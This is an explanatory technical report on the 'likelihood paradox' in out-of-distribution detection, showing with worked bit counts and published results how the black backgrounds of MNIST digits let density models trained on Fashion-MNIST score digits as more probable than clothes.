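# How background pixels distort outlier detection with density models on MNIST-like images

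## What is a density model, and how is it used to find outliers?

A density model is a machine-learning model that estimates how probable an input is under the distribution of its training data. A model trained on pictures of clothes gives any picture of the same size a score, which is higher the more often such a picture should turn up among pictures of clothes. Images with low scores can then be flagged as outliers. Engineers want such a check because a neural network that classifies images will assign a class to any image, even one quite unlike its training images, and may do so with high confidence. Researchers call images from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and images from another source out-of-distribution, or OOD. In 2018 several groups found that the check can fail badly, and one of the clearest failures involves simple, small gray pictures of digits and clothes.

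### Log-likelihood and bits per dimension

The probability of any particular image is tiny, so researchers work with the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability or density that the model assigns to the image. A higher log-likelihood means the image is more probable under the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training images as high as possible.

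Papers on images usually report the same quantity as bits per dimension. This is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, D:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

In bits per dimension, a lower value means a more probable image. A gray image of 28 by 28 pixels has D = 784 dimensions, so if a model gives it 2.958 bits per dimension, the whole image takes 2.958 × 784 ≈ 2,319 bits. Multiplying by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and restoring the minus sign gives a log-likelihood of about −1,607 in natural units. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by 784 × 0.693 ≈ 543 converts the log-likelihood back to bits per dimension.

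*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that the negative base-2 log-likelihood is the average number of bits needed to store the images without loss, using a code built for the model. A pixel with 256 possible gray levels takes 8 bits in raw form, so a raw 784-pixel image takes 784 bytes. At 2.958 bits per dimension, it would take about 290 bytes.

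Gray levels are whole numbers, but many density models treat them as continuous. Such a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating its density at the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-likelihood on the noisy images then cannot exceed that of a corresponding model of the original whole-number images, which keeps the link with compression.

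### Three kinds of density model

An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. The log-likelihood of the image is therefore a sum with one term per pixel. PixelCNN is the autoregressive model relevant to this report.

A normalizing flow uses an invertible function f to map an image x to a point z = f(x), then computes the density of z under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Because f stretches some regions and squeezes others, the model adds a correction for the change in volume: log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) is a normalizing flow.

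A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image to a short code and scores how well the image can be rebuilt from it, with a penalty for codes that deviate from an expected distribution. This score is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which autoregressive models and flows compute exactly.

### Digits and clothes

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed it in a frame of 28 by 28 with its center of mass in the middle. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 0 is background. (Their page calls 0 white, but most software displays it as black, and papers on outliers also treat it as black.) The box covers 400 pixels, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels in every image are background.

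In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built a harder replacement for MNIST from product photographs of the online shop Zalando. The dataset has the same format as MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including dresses, coats, sneakers and bags. They trimmed the empty edges of each photograph, shrank its longer side to 28 pixels, padded the shorter side and inverted the intensities, which turned the light-gray studio backdrop dark. At a glance, the images look like MNIST, with a gray object on black, but each item spans the frame in at least one direction, while MNIST digits have an empty margin around them.

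Because the two sets share a format, a model trained on one can score images from the other without any changes. This makes them convenient for testing outlier detection, and the test should be easy because clothing looks very different from digits.

### Bishop's rule

Christopher Bishop proposed using density to find outliers in 1994, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. In industrial applications, it was hard to show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use, and inputs that differed from the training data were an important potential source of error. He tested the method on a system that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

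Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, restate the rule using a threshold λ. The detector accepts an input x if p(x) > λ and flags it otherwise. The user can set λ so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the probability. If the model is accurate, the rule then mistakenly flags 5% of normal inputs.

Treating low-density images as outliers is appealing partly because it is intuitive. Low density suggests that few training examples fell nearby, so a classifier trained on the same data had little to learn from there. It also fits the everyday meaning of "anomaly", which is something unlikely. And because total probability is fixed at one, a model that assigns more of it to images of clothes must assign less to everything else.

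*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a formal statistical argument for using density to find outliers. Suppose each input comes either from the training distribution, with density p_in, or from some other distribution, with density p_out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, shows that the test that misses the fewest outliers at a given rate of false alarms compares the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x) with a threshold. Nobody knows p_out in advance. Bishop assumed it was constant, meaning that outliers are spread evenly over the whole input space. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how inputs rank, so the best test then only needs to compare p_in(x) with a threshold.

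That assumption is a strong one for images. Images drawn uniformly from all possible 28-by-28 grayscale images look like television static, not handwritten digits. The rule's optimality is therefore little evidence that it works well on outliers such as digits. The remaining reason to use it was the intuition that a model trained on images of clothes would assign digits low probability anyway.

### Measuring success

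Researchers prefer a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution image gets a more normal score than a random OOD image. For example, 100 in-distribution garments and 100 OOD digits form 10,000 garment-digit pairs. If the garment has the higher log-likelihood in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9.

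Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Below that, the ranking is reversed, and a value near zero means that the score separates the two sets almost perfectly but rates nearly every outlier as more normal than nearly every normal image. Reversing the score would fix that one comparison, but it would not give a usable detector, because the user does not know in advance which outliers will appear. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) scored images by their approximate log-likelihood under a VAE trained on MNIST. They got an AUROC of 1.0 against Fashion-MNIST and 0 against rubbish images that they had adjusted to fool the model, so reversing the score would swap the two results.

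### The surprise of 2018

Bishop's idea still had support when deep density models arrived. A panel at a 2017 workshop on Bayesian inference had recommended it again, and the new models captured the distribution of images far better than anything available in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a version of Glow, small enough to fit on one graphics processor, on Fashion-MNIST, then used it to score images of both clothes and digits. They expected the model to assign lower probability to the digits. The table gives their averages in bits per dimension, along with the total bits per image calculated from them.

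| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training set | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test set | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.262 | 989 |

The digits scored better than both the clothes the model had trained on and unseen clothes. The average gap between a digit and an unseen garment is 882 bits, a factor of 2⁸⁸² in density. Overfitting does not explain this gap, because the model scored unseen clothes almost as well as its training clothes.

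The last row of the table shows that a Glow trained on digits encodes a digit in about 450 fewer bits than the Glow trained on clothes, so the clothes model is the worse model of digits. This difference doesn't help Bishop's rule, because the threshold has to be set using the clothes, and a threshold lax enough to accept most clothes will also accept typical digits.

A few extreme images can skew an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted histograms of the log-likelihoods and found that the whole MNIST set had shifted toward higher values. They saw the same shift with a PixelCNN and a VAE, so a peculiarity of Glow is unlikely to be the cause. For instance, an error in Glow's volume correction can't explain the shift in the PixelCNN, which has no such correction.

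The scores did separate some outliers from the training data. Images of random noise scored 8.686 bits per dimension under the Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, more than the 8 bits expected from guessing pixel values uniformly at random, so a threshold would have caught them easily. Noise is close to the kind of outlier that Bishop's assumption describes. The rule also worked when the two datasets were swapped: a Glow trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST the lower likelihood, in line with the perfect AUROC that Choi and colleagues obtained with their VAE.

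A similar reversal occurred with small color photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and measured 3.464 bits per dimension on its test images and 2.389 on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Choi and Jang independently reported this reversal in the same month, October 2018. The later revision of their paper, with Alemi as third author, adds that models of Fashion-MNIST give higher likelihoods to MNIST than to Fashion-MNIST.

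Newer models still have this problem. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) extended the counter-intuitive results to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reported that a diffusion transformer, a more recent design, can fail "catastrophically" at detecting OOD images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the effect the "likelihood paradox" and lists attempted corrections.

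Zhang and Wischik dispute the word "paradox", because nothing in probability theory forbids a model from giving high density to data it was not trained on. This removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why the Glow, the PixelCNN and the VAE gave higher density to digits than to clothes. All three had been trained on tens of thousands of images of clothes and no digits.

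## How does an empty background raise the likelihood of an image?

It is easiest to see why digits score higher than clothes in an autoregressive model, because each pixel adds a separate term to the image's log-likelihood. The model assigns plain black pixels a probability close to 1, so they barely lower the total. A digit has more of these pixels than a garment does, and the resulting gain in log-likelihood is larger than the loss from strokes unlike anything in the training set.

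### One term per pixel

A PixelCNN works through an image row by row from the top left corner. At pixel number d, a neural network takes the earlier pixels, written x_<d, as input and outputs a probability for each value that x_d could have. The log-likelihood of a 784-pixel image is then

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x_<d), summed over d = 1, …, 784

Pixel d adds −log₂ p(x_d | x_<d) bits to an image's negative log-likelihood. It adds 8 bits if the network gave the true value a probability of 1/256, one bit at a probability of 1/2, and only about 0.015 bits at 0.99. Probabilities never exceed one, so no pixel can reduce the total, and an image has a high likelihood when few of its pixels add many bits. Whether those pixels form a shirt or a seven matters only through the number of bits each one adds.

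Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split this sum in two:

log p(x) = Σ_background log p(x_d | x_<d) + Σ_foreground log p(x_d | x_<d)

The paper motivates the split for density models in general by assuming that background and foreground arise independently. An autoregressive model doesn't need that assumption, because its log-likelihood is a sum over pixels and the split only regroups the terms. The prediction for a foreground pixel still depends on the background pixels before it.

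In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a pixel's value is a good guide to whether it belongs to the background or the foreground, because background pixels are black, with a value of zero. A black pixel could also lie inside a garment, but this is less likely because Xiao and colleagues left white products out of Fashion-MNIST, as they contrasted too little with the backdrop. Inverting the photographs would have turned those products almost black.

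### How PixelCNN++ predicts a pixel

The original PixelCNN outputs 256 separate probabilities, one for each gray level. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) point out in *PixelCNN++* that such a network has to learn from scratch that 128 is close to 127. Their model, also called PixelCNN++, treats each pixel value as a continuous brightness rounded to the nearest whole number. The brightness follows a mixture of logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves much like Gaussians.

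Each curve has a location μ, where its center lies, and a scale s, which sets its width. For every pixel the network outputs the locations and scales of K curves, along with weights π that add up to one. The probability of the whole number x is the area under the mixture between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

P(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ [σ((x + 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ)], with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Salimans and colleagues found that about five curves were enough for small color photographs.

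Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Shaken, and Stirred*, describe the location as the model's best guess at the pixel and the scale as its uncertainty. A few numbers show how the two combine. Suppose a pixel's true value is 100 and the network outputs a single curve:

| Location | Scale | Cost of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.1 bits |
| 130 | 10 | 7.8 bits |
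| 130 | 0.5 | about 85 bits |

A narrow curve gives a pixel a high likelihood if it is centered near the pixel's actual value, but a very low likelihood otherwise. Training therefore produces narrow curves only where the model's predictions are reliable.

The formula has an exception at the two ends of the range, which matters a great deal for black backgrounds. For x = 0 the lower limit becomes minus infinity, so black gets the entire left tail of the mixture. White, at 255, gets the right tail. A curve with scale 10 gives a gray pixel at its center a probability of only 0.025. If the curve is centered at 0, it gives black a probability of 0.51, which is a negative log-likelihood of less than one bit. The location can also go below zero. At −50, the same curve gives black a probability of 0.994, and the negative log-likelihood falls to 0.009 bits. Salimans and colleagues saw this treatment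 of the end values as an advantage, because extreme values are common in real images. In CIFAR-10, 255 is much more frequent than the values just below it.

### Black pixels next to black pixels

In an empty background, the pixels above and to the left of the pixel being predicted are black, and that pixel is nearly always black too. Every picture of a garment with some background around it provides training examples of this pattern. PixelCNN++ is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns from the black background around clothes applies directly to the black background around a digit.

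Two experiments on color photographs suggest that much of the score comes from such local patterns. Salimans and colleagues restricted a PixelCNN++ to a patch of pixels, 11 wide and 5 high, just before the one it was predicting. On CIFAR-10 it still reached 3.11 bits per dimension, against 2.92 for the full model. Umapathi and colleagues removed the innermost layers, which handle the longest distances, from a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood of CIFAR-10 test images changed noticeably, but that of the unfamiliar house numbers in SVHN hardly changed, so their high scores depended little on those layers.

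A model can assign high likelihood to a blank image even if its training images don't have black backgrounds. Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, gave an all-black image to a PixelCNN++ trained on the color photographs of CIFAR-10. The image's negative log-likelihood was 0.008 bits per dimension, or about 25 bits over its 3,072 color values, compared with roughly 9,000 bits for an ordinary CIFAR-10 test image. An all-white image had a negative log-likelihood of 0.16 bits per dimension, or about 490 bits.

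A uniform color does not guarantee a high likelihood. When Umapathi and colleagues scored single-color images, the log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to almost 0, depending on the color. This is plausibly due in part to how the model treats the lowest and highest pixel values. A uniform middle tone gets a high likelihood only if the network centers a narrow curve on exactly the right value, whereas for black the network only has to push the curve far to the left.

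### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a model has trained on clothes and that a background pixel costs 0.1 bit in any image. Half of a garment's 784 pixels are background, and each of the 392 foreground pixels costs 6 bits, because fabric is hard to predict even after training on it. The garment costs

392 × 0.1 + 392 × 6 ≈ 2,391 bits, or 3.05 bits per dimension

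Now take a digit with 80% background, which gives it 627 background pixels and 157 stroke pixels. Assume that the model has learned nothing useful about strokes, so each stroke pixel costs 8 bits, the price of a blind guess among 256 equally likely values. The digit costs

627 × 0.1 + 157 × 8 ≈ 1,319 bits, or 1.68 bits per dimension

The digit's negative log-likelihood is more than 1,000 bits lower than the garment's, even though the model predicts the digit's strokes no better than chance. For the two totals to match, each stroke pixel would have to contribute (2,391 − 63)/157 ≈ 14.8 bits, which means the model would have to give each one's true value a probability of about 1 in 29,000.

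Individual pixels can take that many bits to encode, since a confident wrong prediction can be worse than a blind guess. Suppose the network puts 99% of the probability on black and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all 256 values. A bright pixel then takes log₂(25,600) ≈ 14.6 bits. This happens mainly where a stroke begins without warning. Further along, the row above usually shows where the stroke runs, and the neighboring pixels are bright, so the network can predict the stroke better. To reverse the order, stroke pixels would have to take as many bits on average as those unexpected first pixels.

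The calculation has a general form. If an image has n foreground pixels at c bits each, and a background pixel costs b bits, the total is

784b + n(c − b)

The first term is the same for every image, so an outlier gets a higher likelihood than a training image whenever its n(c − b) is smaller. This can happen even when the outlier's c is high, if its n is low enough.

### How much of each image is background?

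The 80% figure for digits is close to the published counts. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the share of nonzero values in the MNIST training set as 0.191, or about 150 pixels per image. *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013) also gives an average of 150. That leaves 634 background pixels, or 80.9%. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports an average of 81.3% for images reduced to pure black and white, with values from 75.1% to 90% across the digits.

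With 634 background pixels and 150 stroke pixels, the digit in the example takes 1,263 bits, or 1.61 bits per dimension. The number of bits per stroke pixel at which the digit would match the garment's 3.05 bits per dimension rises to about 15.5. If background and stroke pixels each take as many bits as in the example, a digit with 90% background would take 0.89 bits per dimension and one with 75.1% would take 2.07, so even the digits with the least background remain well below the garment.

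The half-and-half split for garments is an assumption, but they should have less background than MNIST digits because they fill more of the frame. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports that MNIST has significantly more pixels than Fashion-MNIST that never change, or change in only a few training images. The exact share isn't critical, because at 6 bits per foreground pixel, a garment would need about 74% background to take as few bits as the average digit.

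The result also depends little on the assumed 0.1 bit per background pixel. Under the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, an all-black image took 0.339 bits per dimension. If every background pixel took that many bits, the garment would average 3.17 bits per dimension and the digit 1.80.

The formula also separates two opposing effects on the digit's score. The digit has 242 fewer foreground pixels than the garment, and replacing that many 6-bit pixels with 0.1-bit background pixels reduces the total by about 1,428 bits. The digit's 150 foreground pixels are unfamiliar and each take 2 bits more than a fabric pixel, which adds 300 bits. This penalty is about a fifth of the reduction from the emptier background.

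### What PixelCNN++ measured

Ren and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, using a single logistic curve per pixel. It assigned 2.92 bits per dimension to clothes and 1.64 to MNIST digits. For a whole image, these come to about 2,289 and 1,286 bits, a gap of about 1,000. The example used round numbers and gave 3.05 and 1.61 bits per dimension, so its bit counts are at least realistic.

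The measurements allow a rough estimate of how many bits each foreground pixel takes. If each background pixel takes 0.1 bit, then 1,222 of a digit's 1,286 bits remain for its 150 stroke pixels, or about 8.1 bits each, which is almost exactly what a blind guess would take. The estimate rises to 8.6 bits if background pixels take no bits, and falls to 7.1 if they take the 0.339 bits from Glow. The same calculation for garments gives about 5.7 bits per foreground pixel, if half of each image is background.

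These estimates probably overstate how many bits the strokes take to encode. Some black pixels take far more than 0.1 bit, especially those just past the edge of a stroke, where the network may have predicted that the stroke would continue. The calculation attributes those extra bits to the strokes.

Dalal and colleagues report that a PixelCNN++ trained on digits encodes the MNIST test set at about 0.8 bits per dimension, or some 630 bits per image. Ren and colleagues' model, trained on clothes, needed roughly twice as many bits per digit. The difference of about 660 bits is only a rough estimate of the penalty for not training on digits, because the two models may differ in size and settings. Despite this large penalty, the clothes model encodes a digit in 1,000 fewer bits than a garment.

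Umapathi and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ with five curves per pixel on Fashion-MNIST and compared its predicted locations and scales on the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST test sets. The locations were slightly further from the true pixel values on digits than on clothes, as one would hope for unfamiliar images. But the scales were markedly smaller on digits, meaning the model was much more confident, and this was enough to give digits the higher likelihood. They think the confidence likely comes from the many black background pixels in MNIST, which the model can predict from their neighbors. The per-pixel account predicts this, but averages over whole images can't confirm it because they don't show which pixels had the small scales.

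### Why the failure runs one way

The reversal disappears when Glow is trained on MNIST and scores clothes. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same asymmetry in color photographs, where a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN. Extending the example to a model trained on digits explains the asymmetry for digits and clothes. Suppose stroke pixels now take 4 bits each, which puts a digit close to the 0.8 bits per dimension that Dalal and colleagues give. Fabric pixels are now unfamiliar, so they take 8 bits each, and background pixels still take 0.1 bit.

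| Model trained on | Image scored | Foreground pixels | Bits per foreground pixel | Bits per image | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Garment | 392 | 6 | 2,391 | 3.05 |
| Clothes | Digit | 150 | 8 | 1,263 | 1.61 |
| Digits | Digit | 150 | 4 | 663 | 0.85 |
| Digits | Garment | 392 | 8 | 3,175 | 4.05 |

Under the model trained on clothes, each foreground pixel of a digit takes many bits to encode, but a digit has so few of them that its likelihood is still higher than a garment's. Under the model trained on digits, a garment has a lower likelihood than a digit because it has more foreground pixels and each one takes more bits. For the garment to score as well as a digit, its foreground pixels would have to take less than 1.6 bits each. Even the model trained on clothes needs about 6 bits for each of them, and a model trained only on digits is unlikely to predict them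 better.

Eight bits is probably too low an estimate for a fabric pixel under a model of digits. Umapathi and colleagues describe MNIST images as nearly binary, with strokes almost white and the background almost black. A model trained on them probably puts most of its probability near the two ends of the range, where the gray tones of a coat or a sneaker rarely fall. Garments also reach into the outer parts of the frame, where a model of digits assigns high probability to black.

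A digit model's success at detecting clothes depends on clothes having more foreground than digits, so it is little evidence of how well the model would handle other outliers. At the bits per pixel in the table, an unfamiliar image with fewer than 74 foreground pixels would take fewer bits to encode than the average digit, and a completely black image would take only 78 bits.

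## What is the evidence that background pixels drive the scores?

The worked example assumes the pixels' log-likelihoods, so it shows only that an empty background could reverse the ranking. Ren and colleagues tested a trained model on real images, and their results fit this explanation well. Most of the evidence is correlational, though, because it compares images that differ in much more than their background.

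### Emptier images score higher

Ren and colleagues trained a fairly small PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, with two blocks of five residual layers (layers that add their output to their input) and 32 filters per layer. They trained it for 50,000 steps of 32 images each, or about 27 passes through the training set. They then scored equal numbers of test images from Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

They repeated this ten times with different starting weights and a different order of training images. The mean AUROC was 0.089, with a standard error of 0.002, so a random digit had a higher likelihood than a random garment in about 91% of pairs. The results varied too little between runs for an unlucky run to explain them. For one run, with an AUROC of 0.091, they plotted the log-likelihood of each image against the share of its pixels that were zero. The Pearson correlation was 0.85, so a straight line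 would account for about 72% of the variance in log-likelihood.

Across both datasets combined, the share of black pixels would correlate strongly with the score partly because digits have more black pixels than clothes and also score higher. Any other feature that separates the two sets, such as the amount of gray, would correlate with the score too. Comparisons within each dataset are more informative because the images are all of the same kind. The garments with the highest likelihood were mostly sandals, and the digits with the highest likelihood were mostly 1s. Both have a large share of black pixels. For sandals, this is partly due to how Xiao and colleagues prepared the photographs. A sandal fills the frame from side to side but is low, so the space above and below it is black.

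In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan et al. (2021) found the same ordering in a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The garments with the highest likelihoods had many black pixels, while those with the lowest had many intermediate grays.

Ren and colleagues also drew heat maps for 16 random test images from each dataset. Each map shows log p(x_d | x_<d) for every pixel, with lighter gray for higher values. The background was light in both datasets, and they concluded that background pixels dominate the likelihood and cause the high scores of digits.

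Background pixels "dominate" the score only indirectly, raising it by taking up space that pixels needing more bits would otherwise fill. In the worked example, the 634 background pixels of an average digit add only about 63 of its 1,263 bits, and the strokes add the rest. The heat maps show where the bits come from, because the values in each map add up to the image's log-likelihood. They don't show how the score would change if the same digit had less background around it.

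### Confidence without accuracy

Umapathi and colleagues' PixelCNN++ was slightly less accurate on digits than on clothes but much more confident, so its confidence, not its accuracy, raises the likelihood of these outliers. By contrast, a model trained on the color photographs of CIFAR-10 predicted the house numbers of SVHN both more accurately and more confidently than CIFAR-10 test images.

One image can have both larger errors and a higher likelihood than another because both measures are averages over the whole image. Suppose the model misses each of a digit's 150 stroke pixels by 40 gray levels and predicts the black pixels perfectly. The average error is 150 × 40 / 784 ≈ 7.7 levels. A garment with errors of 14 levels on each of 392 foreground pixels has a lower average error, 7.0. But the model can safely use a narrow curve for 634 of the digit's pixels and only 392 of the garment's,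 so the digit can still have the higher likelihood.

These numbers are invented. A direct check would average the predicted scales separately over background and foreground pixels.

### The digit 1

More evidence about emptiness comes from a different kind of model. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, worked with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random code z into an image G(z). A GAN does not report densities, so they calculated the density of each generated image from the density of its code and the amount by which G stretches the space around it:

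P(x) = P(z) · |det(∂Gᵀ∂G)|^(−1/2)

They then trained a second network, a regressor, to predict these log-densities from the images alone, and used it to score real MNIST digits. The most probable digits were all 1s, and the least probable were digits with more loops.

Krusinga and colleagues see the high density assigned to 1s as correct density estimation. In MNIST, 1s are well aligned and look much alike, so they cluster tightly in pixel space and form a region of very high density. When the researchers removed every 1 from the training set and repeated the procedure, the most probable test digits were still 1s. Clustering among training 1s can't explain that result. They attribute it to the constant black background, because a 1 is mostly black and therefore close to many other digits in pixel space.

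One weakness of the experiment is that the regressor had also never seen a 1, so its high scores might reflect how it extrapolates to new images rather than the GAN's density.

When Krusinga and colleagues trained a regressor to predict the density of the code z, without the stretching term, the preference for 1s disappeared and the most probable digits were a varied mix. They attribute this to distances between codes, which reflect the content of images better than distances between pixels do. The stretching term may explain the difference more directly. Small changes to the code of a 1 alter few pixels because most of the image stays black, so G should stretch the space less there and the pixel density should be higher. However, they also changed the GAN's training objective to give the codes more structure, so the different result may not be due only to leaving out the stretching term.

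### Changing the background alone

The most direct test would keep the same object and change the amount of background around it. The figures in the worked example can be used to predict the result. MNIST digits fit in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so enlarging one to fill the 28-by-28 frame would multiply its number of stroke pixels by (28/20)² = 1.96. Shrinking a garment into the 20-by-20 box and padding it with black would divide its number of foreground pixels by the same factor.

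| Image scored by the model trained on clothes | Foreground pixels | Bits per image | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment, unchanged | 392 | 2,391 | 3.05 |
| Garment, shrunk and padded | 200 | 1,258 | 1.60 |
| Digit, unchanged | 150 | 1,263 | 1.61 |
| Digit, enlarged | 294 | 2,401 | 3.06 |

If the average log-likelihoods of background and foreground pixels stayed the same, the padded garment would score like a digit and the enlarged digit like a garment. In practice these averages would change somewhat, because enlarged strokes are smoother and easier to predict, while shrinking a garment packs its details more closely together. A large shift in the predicted direction would still be much stronger evidence than a correlation. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Krusinga and colleagues ran this test.

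Published experiments have changed the color of the background. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) used two largely white datasets as outliers for Fashion-MNIST: Omniglot (handwritten characters) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The study added inverted copies, in which a pixel of value x becomes 255 − x, because the white originals were "artificially easy" to detect. A character has the same amount of empty background on white as on black, which suggests that an empty background helps an outlier pass as normal only if its color matches the background of the training images. However, inversion also turns dark strokes bright, so it does not isolate the effect of the background.

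Chauhan and colleagues tested their VAE on images of a single gray level, from black to white, so no object could affect the likelihood. The likelihood followed a U-shape, high for black and white and low in between. The high likelihood of plain white images is hard to reconcile with white-background outliers being easy to detect. The backgrounds in those datasets may have been light gray rather than pure white, or the characters and toys may have lowered the scores.

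Chauhan and colleagues also adjusted the score by subtracting from each image's log-likelihood the value the image would get if the VAE rebuilt it perfectly. This removes the built-in advantage of black and white pixels. The AUROC for digits against clothes rose to 1, though part of the improvement may have come from stretching the contrast of all images beforehand.

Umapathi and colleagues held the number of black pixels fixed in another way, by comparing each image's log-likelihood with those of its rotated and mirrored copies, which contain the same pixels in different places. Summing the differences, after a first filter for images with very low likelihoods, gave an AUROC of 0.98 on clothes against digits. The model had therefore learned something about how pixels are arranged in images of clothes that was not apparent from its raw likelihood. This supports the view that simple pixel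 statistics dominate the score, but it does not isolate the effect of the background, because rotation also preserves the object's gray levels and most of its local texture.

Such results can easily mislead, as a recent intervention shows. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbed the inputs of a normalizing flow, more strongly the less they resembled a stored set of in-distribution examples. The flow then assigned higher likelihoods to in-distribution images than to outliers, as it should. It did so even when noise replaced the original images entirely. Likelihood clearly responds to the amount of disorder in an image, but the comparison with the stored examples had already separated the outliers from the in-distribution images.

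### Counting black pixels

If the background accounts for so much of the score, just counting black pixels should separate clothes from digits quite well. Suppose that images of clothes are 50% black on average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that images of digits are 81% black with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that both follow a bell curve. Flagging the images with the most black pixels would then give an AUROC of about 0.975.

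That rule assumes we already know the outliers will be emptier. A fairer rule, which flags images whose count is far from the garment average in either direction, would still reach an AUROC of about 0.95. If the standard deviation for garments is 20 points, the two rules' AUROCs fall to 0.93 and 0.87. These are estimates from assumed spreads, but even the lowest is far above the PixelCNN++'s 0.089. An AUROC above 0.9 on this pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned what clothes look like.

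In other studies, similar baselines have performed about as well as more elaborate detectors. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes one that only counts blue pixels. With airplanes from CIFAR-10 as the class to detect, it reached an AUROC of 0.68, comparable with the other models in the study. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) compared detectors with a trivial rule that scores each point by its distance from the average of the data, and most of them did only marginally better.

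Holding out one class of a dataset as the outlier means all the images come from the same source, which reduces the problem for color photographs. In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), a simple model of individual pixel values reached an average precision of 96.8% or more on two of three outlier datasets for CIFAR-10. On held-out CIFAR-10 classes, its average precision was only 11.2%, and guessing would give about 10% if the held-out class made up a tenth of the test images.

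Digits are different because some take much more ink than others. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) held out each MNIST digit in turn and trained several detectors on the other nine. The table gives the AUROC for two density models, an ordinary autoencoder that scores images by how badly it rebuilds them, and the paper's own method, a normalized autoencoder. During training, the normalized autoencoder finds images it rebuilds too easily and raises their reconstruction error.

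| Digit held out | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.803 | 0.757 | 0.819 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.663 | 0.843 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.663 | 0.734 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.364 | 0.483 | 0.661 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.561 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.978 |
| 6 | 0.583 | 0.596 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| 7 | 0.326 | 0.307 | 0.542 | 0.975 |
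| 8 | 0.721 | 0.810 | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| 9 | 0.426 | 0.497 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.545 | 0.677 | 0.955 |

Glow and PixelCNN++ do worst on 1 and 7, which take little ink, and best on 0 and 8, which take a lot. Glow's average AUROC over the ten tests is 0.505, almost what it would be if the choice of training digits made no difference to the ranking. A score that ignores which digit is missing from the training set, such as the number of bright pixels, must average exactly 0.5 when the classes are equally large. If a random 0 scores higher than a random 1 95% of the time, the 1 scores higher the other 5%, and every other pair of digits also adds up to 100%.

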